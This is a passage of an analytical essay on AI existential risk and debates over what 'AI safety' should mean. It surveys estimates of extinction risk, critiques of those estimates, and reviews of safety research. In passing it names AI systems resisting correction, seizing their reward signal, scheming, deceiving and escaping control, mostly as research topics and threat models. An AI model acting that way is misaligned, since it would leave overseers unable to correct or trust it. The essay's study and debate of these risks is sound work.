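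Suppose the risk were a thousand times smaller, which is how far apart the estimates of NASA's managers and engineers were. At 0.001%, the same precautions would save 8,000 lives on average, at $125 million each, and regulators would reject them as more than ten times too expensive. The precautions become worth their cost at a risk of about one in 8,000, so deciding whether to spend the trillion dollars requires knowing whether the true probability is above or below that.

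Uncertainty about the size of the risk makes the trillion-dollar plan a gamble, but it matters much less for a cheaper precaution. If $1 billion of research removed only a thousandth of a 1% risk, it would save 80,000 lives on average, for $12,500 each. If the risk were 0.001%, it would save 80 lives for $12.5 million each, which is close to what regulators accept.

The fraction *f* is as hard to know as *p*. Research that makes AI easier to control might also make it easier to sell, and so speed up the development of dangerous systems. In that case *f* could be negative.

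### Probabilities with nothing behind them

Price accepts that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and come from experts' judgement, but he argues that people have to work with what they have, since doing nothing is also a choice. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that for extinction from AI there is almost nothing to base an estimate on. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would believe it without asking for evidence, and that a probability of extinction deserves the same treatment.

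One way a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it is to count similar events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried to find reference classes for extinction from AI, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these measures how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

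Another way is to calculate the number from a model that people have good reason to trust, as scientists do for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge one should hit the Earth. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. No one has seen such an impact, so this danger is hypothetical in the same sense as AI extinction, but there is no tested model for calculating the risk of AI extinction.

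That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and forecasters with excellent records spent months trying to change one another's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert forecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

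Both medians are well above the example's one in 8,000, so even the more sceptical group would have spent the trillion dollars. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this shows the danger of using such numbers at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we couldn't use forecasters' records to decide whom to trust. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she says 1% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and worsens her score very little each time. Showing reliably that she was worse would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a common way of marking forecasts, and about a trillion with the Brier score, another common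 method.

A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers ten thousandfold and keep an excellent reputation. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has good reason to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection also raises the estimates, because people who think AI is extraordinarily powerful are more likely to study it and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

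*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends numerical estimates, arguing that they let people check who has been right about AI progress. This is true of questions such as when a model will pass a given test, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts. But the example of the two forecasters shows why success on those questions is a poor guide to who is right about extinction.

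Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows that nobody could detect an exaggeration, but not that anybody has exaggerated. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they could be confident that restricting AI would be a mistake if nobody can say how large the risk is. They had partly answered this in a footnote, where they argued that the high estimates were the ones that needed checking because people were using them to argue for laws that limit freedom.

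Price and his opponents both believe that one side should bear a heavier burden of proof, but they disagree about which. Price relies on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that an emergency room would rather admit many patients with harmless chest pains than send home one who is having a heart attack, while a criminal court would rather free some guilty people than convict an innocent one. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room case, so people who want to dismiss the danger have the most to prove. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more like the court case, because the state would be taking away somebody's liberty. Price is right about the decision to investigate a danger, which is like admitting a patient for tests. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about making it a crime to publish a model, since that is much closer to a conviction.

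### Pascal's mugging

A rule that a big enough loss justifies action at any probability seems to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him far more than it contains the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger keeps raising his offer until even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of getting it has a higher expected value than the wallet.

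Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in AI safety. Some people count everyone who might ever live, including simulated people, and conclude that extinction would be unimaginably bad, so preventing it comes before everything else, whatever the evidence. The calculation above avoids this by counting only people now alive, but at a probability of one in a million, it would justify hardly any expensive precautions.

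Price gives two replies to the mugging objection. He says that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that in any case the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He is right that 5% is far higher than the probability Pascal gives the mugger. But the mugger could also say he is 95% certain to pay, and Pascal would still think it very unlikely because he has no reason to believe him. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute whether there are good reasons to believe the warnings about AI. Price's second reply therefore depends on his first, and on how far experts' opinions can be trusted.

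### What AI researchers think

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 round, which was published in 2026. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", summarizes the general mood. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains the method in the group's *FAQ*, using as her example the 2023 round, which asked 2,778 respondents almost the same questions.

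In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked people how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Other respondents were asked only about the next hundred years, or only about disasters that result from people's inability to control AI. Those versions had medians of 5% or 10%.

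Of the respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, according to Grace and her co-authors in the journal version of the 2023 results.

The 2023 survey went to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% responded. Such a low response rate could bias the results if people who fear extinction are keener to take part. Grace's team tried to prevent this by paying respondents about $50 and describing the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. The best evidence that they succeeded is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no obvious reason to use the survey to make a point.

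The result probably reflects what AI researchers say when asked, but that doesn't make it a good estimate of the danger. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which other researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace points out that she knows of only one such result, and that nobody who means 0.0001% would round it to 5%. But the trillion-dollar decision above changed when the probability fell by a factor of a thousand, and the change of wording here lowered the answers by far more.

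Researchers' other forecasts have also changed a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in 2022 they expected an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. A similar survey a year later gave 2047. New chatbots had appeared in the meantime, so it was reasonable to revise the estimate, but one that moves 13 years in a single year cannot have been very firm.

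It is also unclear whether these people are experts on the question. Somebody who knows how to train a neural network may know little about how a government would respond to a system that escaped. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe.) This is as much a reason to doubt the experts who dismiss the danger as those who are alarmed by it.

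The question also combines extinction with "disempowerment", and Grace thinks many respondents may have had something other than extinction in mind. Newspapers often left this out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that reported researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

The word "catastrophe" can mislead in a similar way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They thought 18 of these risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing much changed. But the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and an AI failure could cost that much without killing anyone.

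In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several researchers gave much higher figures than the survey's median. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some of them. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's preferences, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The researchers were answering different questions, so averaging their answers would be pointless.

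Surveys show that some people who work on AI are worried about extinction, contrary to what people used to say. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. When thousands of people who know a technology well think it might end in disaster, that is a reason to find out whether they are right. Grace makes much the same case for her survey, though she says there is little reason to think the forecasts themselves are highly reliable.

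### What precaution costs

Defenders of precaution sometimes write as if the *C* in the formula were small. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures could do a great deal of harm. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep it under control as a tool, and that it will change the economy over decades, since companies take a long time to turn new methods into products and reorganise work around them. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They think "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, is incoherent.

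If they are right, laws designed to contain a superintelligence would leave a few firms in charge of an ordinary but very valuable technology, which would increase inequality. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause.

Price's principle reveals a weakness in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they regard as the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. But hardly anyone buys fire insurance because they expect a fire in a typical year. A person could agree that AI will most likely be a normal technology and still want protection in case it isn't.

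Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of AI's effect on jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary laws. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that nobody has demonstrated, burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the usual democratic process.

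Defenders mainly compare AI with nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked reasonably well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to control which models anyone could publish or even use, and tighten these controls as the technology became cheaper.

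Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments spent the time and money on defence. When the first internet worms spread, teenagers could bring down major shopping websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at repairing it, and governments did not restrict computers. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend helping hospitals, schools and power grids to find their own weaknesses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can easily buy the ingredients of a pathogen. They admit that this needs a competent government and that the American one has done little of it so far. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

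Resilience seems to work better against hackers and terrorists, the subject of most of the 2026 essay, than against a loss of control. Some measures would help with both, since a laboratory that screens its orders will stop a dangerous one whether a person or an AI placed it. But societies usually become resilient by recovering from attacks and fixing what went wrong. People who fear extinction think that the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover, or that an AI able to outplan its opponents would find the weaknesses nobody had fixed. If so, resilience would still help with other dangers, but it would not prevent the one they care most about.

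### The objection that survives

Planning for a catastrophe can be reasonable even if it has not happened; otherwise, planning for a large asteroid would be unreasonable too. The danger is also worth studying despite being speculative, because studying it takes few resources, a large share of AI researchers take it seriously, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority.

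The objection that still holds is that a guessed probability, even a famous scientist's, cannot by itself justify a costly or coercive law. No one has a method for telling whether the chance of extinction is 5% or one in 100,000, and some policies would be sensible at the first figure and foolish at the second. Anyone who proposes such a law therefore needs evidence about the steps in the argument, such as whether AI systems do acquire the wrong goals and resist correction. The same objection applies to anyone who opposes the law because they think the risk is negligible, since that is also a guess.

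Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments choose policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. The reader who asked whether uncertainty cuts both ways proposed that the policies should also help if the risk turned out to be high. A ban on training advanced models fails the first test, and better defenses for hospitals may not be enough to pass the second. A rule requiring companies to be able to stop any AI system mid-task has a fair chance of passing both, because the people who run a hospital or a bank would want that ability even if no AI ever tried to take over the world.

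## The proposal to make "AI safety" cover every harm from AI

Being able to stop an AI system mid-task guards against both small and catastrophic harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the research behind such protections forms one field, and that "AI safety" is the right name for it. They would have specialists use the phrase the way newcomers already understand it. If everyone did, it would no longer be a euphemism.

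The two philosophers say they care about the definition of "AI safety" because of its practical effects. The boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with, which projects win funding and which experts a government consults. They therefore ask which definition would best serve its purpose, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering.

### Three definitions and two jobs

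They also consider a third meaning, besides the broad and catastrophic ones, under which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers look for hazards, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the risk. On this definition, research counts as AI safety only if it applies these methods to AI. Sharing the engineers' aim of preventing harm would not be enough, since that would bring back the broad meaning.

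A definition should first explain what unites the work people already call AI safety. That work includes philosophy papers on whether an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power, and software that detects when a model receives an unusual input. Under the broad meaning, they belong together because both are attempts to prevent harm from AI. The engineering definition excludes the philosophy, along with proposals to license large models. The catastrophic meaning does not easily account for the software, which is as useful against small failures as against large ones.

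Most technical research in the field consists of experiments on existing models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who reviewed the literature, likewise point to decades of work on making AI robust and reliable. Small and large harms can also have the same cause. For example, a chatbot may produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both.

The second job is to help reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses its projects by how much harm they will probably prevent. The second does the same but counts only catastrophes from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the other two reject some useful projects without considering their merits.

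Their best example is a pair of research papers that report the same experiments on today's models, but only one includes the claim that the results will carry over to more dangerous future systems. Under the catastrophic meaning, only that paper is safety research, even though the extra claim may be a guess. Such claims will mostly come from people who already fear a catastrophe, so the definition keeps others out of the field.

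The comparison of the three communities is less convincing because it leaves out everyone outside them. A cancer charity that turns down every proposal about heart disease does heart patients no harm if another charity pays for that research. A specialised field does damage only if it takes money or attention that other work needs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the catastrophic meaning of "AI safety" has this effect, particularly on whom governments consult, but they do not measure it.

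Their practical proposals are modest. Research on discrimination and research on catastrophe should appear at the same conferences and in the same journals, or in new ones if the existing ones can't accommodate both. People who study toxic chatbots should follow the work on what happens inside models, and people who study deception by AI should learn from research on misinformation. Companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Funders should consider projects that do not mention catastrophe.

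Some of this cooperation has already happened. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) looked for work that people with different priorities could agree was useful. Kirk-Giannini co-wrote it with Krueger and Krakovna, who have both worked on existential risk. Krueger prefers a separate name for that risk, so people can evidently work together without agreeing on what to call the field.

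### The people around the machine

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson (2023) noted in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short piece in *Science*, that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They argued that AI safety's technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, rules and incentives around it, could limit both present and potential dangers.

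The British police forces that lobbied to use biased face-matching software illustrate the argument that harm from AI depends on people's decisions as well as on the technology. The same applies to catastrophe. An AI company could have a perfectly reliable off switch, but its executive might refuse to use it because a competitor is two weeks behind.

Some people who fear extinction from AI agree. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) warned researchers against looking for a technical field that is sure to help humanity no matter how others apply it. Critch wrote that no such field exists, and that alignment is no exception.

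Lazar also helped to organise a meeting of safety and ethics researchers at Stanford in November 2023. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes an argument that the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented there. It starts from a theorem he had proved with Simon Zhuang about a machine whose goal leaves out some of the things its owner cares about. Under fairly mild assumptions, if the machine keeps optimising for that goal, it eventually makes its owner's situation arbitrarily bad.

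Suppose a city tells an AI to adjust the traffic lights so that drivers wait as little as possible, and nobody measures how long pedestrians wait. At first the AI may find ways to save drivers time without making anyone else wait longer. After that, it can save drivers more time only by making pedestrians wait longer, and it will keep doing so until they can hardly cross the road.

Safety researchers use this result to explain why a powerful AI with an incomplete goal would be dangerous. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the same mathematics applies when the goal leaves out a group of people, who end up worse off than before. A standard argument for fearing advanced AI is therefore also an argument for consulting everyone it affects. However, the theorem assumes that the things people care about are independent, which is often false. For example, most drivers are sometimes pedestrians, so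 they would object to a system that helped drivers by harming pedestrians.

At the same workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic reported an attempt at such consultation. About 1,000 people, chosen to represent the American population, proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. A model trained on their rules performed as well as one trained on the company's own rules and was slightly less biased.

Some officials accepted the broad view. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which had held the panel on the meaning of "AI safety" in March 2024, recommended that the American AI Safety Institute treat AI safety as "an expansive field". Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises the committee's findings. The institute was renamed a year later, and its new name does not include "safety".

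### The complaint from safety engineers

Engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West call what AI companies have done to this idea "safety revisionism", and their complaint is mostly about method.

If the pressure in a boiler climbs too high about once a year, and society will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the safety valve may fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it has to open. That requirement falls in the second-strictest of the engineers' four levels. The requirement follows from the tolerable risk, and somebody then has to prove that the valve meets it.

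As Gebru and Torres pointed out, nobody can do this for a system with no particular purpose. Aviation authorities certify each aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no test for every kind of vehicle. AI companies instead test general abilities, or hire people to provoke a model into harmful answers, which they call "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the AI version shows little about whether a model is fit for any specific job.

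They think this loose usage has made safety easy to mock. JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in which he said the future of AI would be won by building things such as "reliable power plants", whose reliability depends in large part on safety engineering.

Safety engineers disagree about whether the meaning of "safety" has expanded or shrunk. Besides spreading to injustice and extinction, the word has, according to Fearnley and Habli, spread to milder harms, such as low mood after too much time with a chatbot. The Computer Says Kill podcast episode *The AI Safety Circus w/ Heidy Khlaaf* presents Khlaaf as arguing that the industry is trying to "redefine and shrink" an established field. They could both be right, since "safety" may now cover more kinds of harm while requiring less proof.

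Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal would not address the missing proof. They define AI safety research by its aim, so a worthless safety test counts if whoever wrote it hoped to prevent harm. They don't require engineering methods because traditional engineers have never dealt with anything like an autonomous AI agent. But they are defining a field of research, while Khlaaf and Myers West are defending a standard for products. Both can have what they want if "AI safety" is a broad name for the research and nobody calls a system "safe" without saying for what use and by what standard.

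Lawmakers have also confused the two senses. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The Blueprint took something like the engineers' view and included discrimination. The bill was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could be safe under either document and unsafe under the other.

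Wang thinks this vagueness can be useful. He calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different groups share loosely enough to cooperate without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order could therefore deal with civil rights, jobs and biological weapons under one heading. But a term everyone can accept is also useful to people whose policies have little to do with preventing harm. Wang describes how American limits on selling chips to China came to look like a safety measure, although the resulting tension might increase the danger as easily as reduce it.

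### How present harms might add up to a catastrophe

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many of the catastrophes people fear are larger versions of harms that AI ethics already studies. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) develops this idea furthest. In the usual picture, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligence causes a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the "accumulative" picture, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

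Her example is set in 2040, though much of what it describes has already begun, and none of it is fatal. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos are so common that people no longer know which news to believe. Governments watch their citizens constantly, so people have stopped saying what they think and no longer trust those in power. Criminals have taken over millions of badly protected fridges and other household devices, which they use to attack power and communication networks.

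Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable because trading programs react to one another, crash. People riot. False stories spread during the blackout, and official denials are useless because nobody believed officials even before it. Minor faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and telephone networks become serious. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into large wars.

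Each stage is worse because of damage from an earlier one. A society that trusted its government might have recovered from the same blackout after a few bad weeks. This is the strongest part of Kasirzadeh's case, and it supports building the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

The scenario is weaker evidence that such a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh says that a modest shock could be enough once society is fragile, but an attack on the grids of three continents is a large one. Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and she responds that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But the pandemic also showed that a connected world can recover from a shock that reaches every country. She acknowledges that the idea needs to be tested with simulations, and she argues only that it is no less plausible than the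 decisive picture.

The two kinds of risk also call for different policies. Kasirzadeh suggests international monitoring of advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. To guard against an accumulative one, she suggests that a separate body monitor each sector and share its data, much as financial regulators look for signs that one bank's trouble could bring down others. A government could adopt either policy in the name of AI safety and neglect the other.

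Continuity is a good reason for researchers to study some harms together, but concern about discrimination shouldn't depend on it, because discrimination would be wrong even if it never contributed to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh says that not all social harms have existential implications. If unfair loans counted as a safety problem only because they might help to end civilisation, "AI safety" would still be only about catastrophe.

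### Which harms would come first

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a community in which researchers rank projects by how much harm they can expect to prevent. That requires estimating probabilities, including the probability of harm from artificial general intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure.

Suppose a funder has $1 million and two proposals. One would correct a fault in hospital software and prevent about five deaths. The other is alignment research that would remove a millionth of the risk of extinction. If that risk is 1%, the research saves 80 lives on average, counting only the eight billion people now alive, and the funder should choose it. If the risk is 0.001%, the research saves less than a tenth of a life on average, and the hospital should get the money. The two proposals save the same number of lives on average if the risk is about one in 1,600.

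Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that their definition would give catastrophe a lower priority. They reply that work on preventing catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it does not. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, would presumably disagree. A new definition would give neither side a reason to change its mind, but it would require people who put extinction first to argue for that ranking.

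The ranking also needs a common unit of harm. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an example from Chauncey Starr, the nuclear risk analyst. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day each, yet many of us would think the first case worse. It is even harder to say how many humiliating police stops are as bad as a death.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that exist, so a funder who wants to see results might favour work on present harms. One who trusts arguments based on very large numbers might favour work on hypothetical dangers instead.

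### Whether so broad a term is still useful

After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti made a similar point by noting that nobody expects the American agency that protects people from injury at work to deal with discrimination and redundancies too. Fearnley and Habli, who quote both men, warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept could become "operationally meaningless".

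The word "crime" covers both murder and shoplifting but is still useful because people can name the offence when they need to. "AI safety" could work the same way if speakers said which harm they meant, as Anthony Aguirre asked them to in 2024. Fearnley and Habli see an advantage in the broad sense because engineers who write a safety case can no longer assume that readers know which harm they mean.

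But a politician can promise to be tough on crime and then pursue only shoplifters. People who fear extinction similarly worry that an AI safety institute could spend its whole budget on deepfakes and fraud, publish excellent reports and never examine whether anybody could lose control of an AI. The broad meaning would make this omission harder to notice, because the institute's work would still fit its name. Krueger recalls that some people who fear extinction switched to "alignment" years ago, and broadening "AI safety" again would probably lead more of them to use such terms.

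Some of them also reject the goal itself. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that the goal is to "prevent all harms from AI". The author expects misaligned AGI to destroy humanity, but does not treat safety as infinitely important and points out that ordinary engineers don't either. The author's goal is to use AI to bring about a nearly ideal long-term future "without slaughtering literally everybody as a side-effect". For people who think like this, the broad meaning includes too many minor harms and leaves out the future they hope for, which is the part Torres finds most objectionable.

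Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object if these people chose another name, because they say that their argument applies to any separate discipline devoted to existential risk. Their reasons don't justify going that far. Hospitals have burns units because severe burns need special skills, and this doesn't imply that other injuries matter less. A specialist group that openly said its subject was extinction would not mislead anyone.

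### What is wrong with AI besides harm

The broad meaning still leaves out much of AI ethics, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge. They say that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally described in terms of harm. People may value an explanation of a decision for its own sake, even if it prevents no harm. And when AI has already hurt somebody, holding the company accountable is mainly a matter of justice.

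A woman rejected by a faulty hiring model may want an explanation, a human review of her application, and compensation. Correcting the model protects later applicants but gives her none of these.

Chen's worry about accepting "safe AI" as the goal applied even to Kamala Harris's London speech, which covered "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to communities and institutions.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini can answer that other fields exist for these questions and that one piece of research can belong to several fields. But that answer is hard to reconcile with their advice that companies merge their ethics and safety teams. If the merged team's job is to prevent harm, there may be nobody whose job is to ask whether the company is entitled to make a decision in the first place. The team would need a wider remit than safety as Harding and Kirk-Giannini define it.

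### AlgorithmWatch's alternative

The non-profit AlgorithmWatch tries to take both present and distant dangers seriously without judging every issue by harm alone. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks, but they object to making AGI the sole focus. They say many people assume that AGI is coming and ask only how to align it, when governments could also ask whether anyone should build it.

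They also reject calculations that multiply a small chance of extinction by all the generations that might follow. They think these are designed to override other moral positions, such as the view that nobody may violate a person's basic rights to benefit others. The objection is weaker against calculations that count only people now alive, like the one for the funder with $1 million.

Loi and colleagues describe their own path from present harms to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that cannot cooperate cannot deal with an existential threat. For example, if a government uses AI to spy on journalists, there may soon be nobody who can make it keep its promises, including a promise to limit dangerous AI. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI. They also suggest that longtermists neglect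 it because long causal chains are hard to model, but concede that establishing such a bias would take empirical research.

Loi and colleagues propose putting rights first. AlgorithmWatch develops ways to assess how an AI system will affect people's fundamental rights, and it has examined how chatbots handled elections in Germany and Switzerland. It also investigates data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. Loi and colleagues hope this will leave behind institutions "capable of facing whatever future arrives".

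That would be worth doing even if nobody ever built an AGI, and strong institutions would help with AGI too. Loi and colleagues promise "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but all the work they describe concerns systems already in use. Even a parliament with real power over AI companies would need someone to find out whether the companies could switch off their latest model.

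## What work called AI safety is actually about

Very little of the research published as "AI safety" is the sort of work many people picture when they hear that the term really means protection from AGI, such as testing whether a company could switch off its latest model. That doesn't necessarily refute the claim that the term in practice means danger from AGI, because a paper's subject doesn't always show what its author is worried about. People can study an ordinary chatbot, for example, because they are afraid of its successors.

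### What the papers study

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to find out which risks the papers addressed. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, showed no sign of being motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use.

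| Risk | What the papers study | Papers | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Models that make mistakes when data are messy | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can inspect | 72 | 15.2% |
| System misspecification | Designers who misjudge what a system needs to do | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control enforcement | Systems whose goals differ from what people want | 57 | 12.0% |
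| Unsafe exploration | Machines that do damage while learning by trial and error | 54 | 11.4% |
| Adversarial attack | Inputs that somebody has altered to fool a model | 49 | 10.3% |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions that change after training | 47 | 9.9% |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and superintelligence | 20 | 4.2% |

The numbers add up to 475, so some of the 383 papers must have been counted under more than one risk. The smallest group contains the papers directly about existential risk, along with mathematical work on how idealised agents would behave. Most of the 383 papers were practical. In 115, researchers developed and tested algorithms, and in another 86 they trained agents in simulations. Only 15 papers were purely philosophical.

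The search terms made a result like this likely. In machine learning, "robust" often describes a method that copes with messy data, so searching for it finds many papers on noise and outliers, which were the largest group. The search also left out the online forums where people who fear AGI do much of their writing, and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, including many from AI companies. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps.

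However, some of the other groups also contain research relevant to AGI. "Lack of control enforcement" includes papers on agents that seize control of their own reward signal and on systems that develop a goal of their own during training. These are standard reasons to expect AGI to go wrong, so the 20 papers in the smallest group are not a reliable count of the research relevant to AGI.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Its definition of safety was deliberately close to the catastrophic meaning. It counted papers about understanding very capable systems, getting them to do what people intend, or preventing catastrophes caused by misuse or loss of control, and put general work on reliability in a separate class. Under this definition, 2,182 papers were about safety, and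 their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

Even here, few papers are about the dangers that made the field famous. Silva counts 28, or 1.3%, on the topics closest to a catastrophe: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, 2 on keeping control of models that might be working against their users, and 1 on biological risks. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the papers.

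That count understates concern about AGI because it leaves out neighbouring topics. Adding scalable oversight, the mathematics of idealised agents, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave raises it to 181 papers, or 8%. Including interpretability and alignment training as well raises it to 61%. The answer therefore depends mainly on whether studying the inside of a chatbot counts as work on AGI.

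Abstracts seldom settle what AI safety work is about, though the usual subject of a safety paper is the model itself and what it does. Of the safety papers' abstracts, 37% mention no harm of any kind and only 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% for ethics papers. Among interpretability papers, 2% mention such harm.

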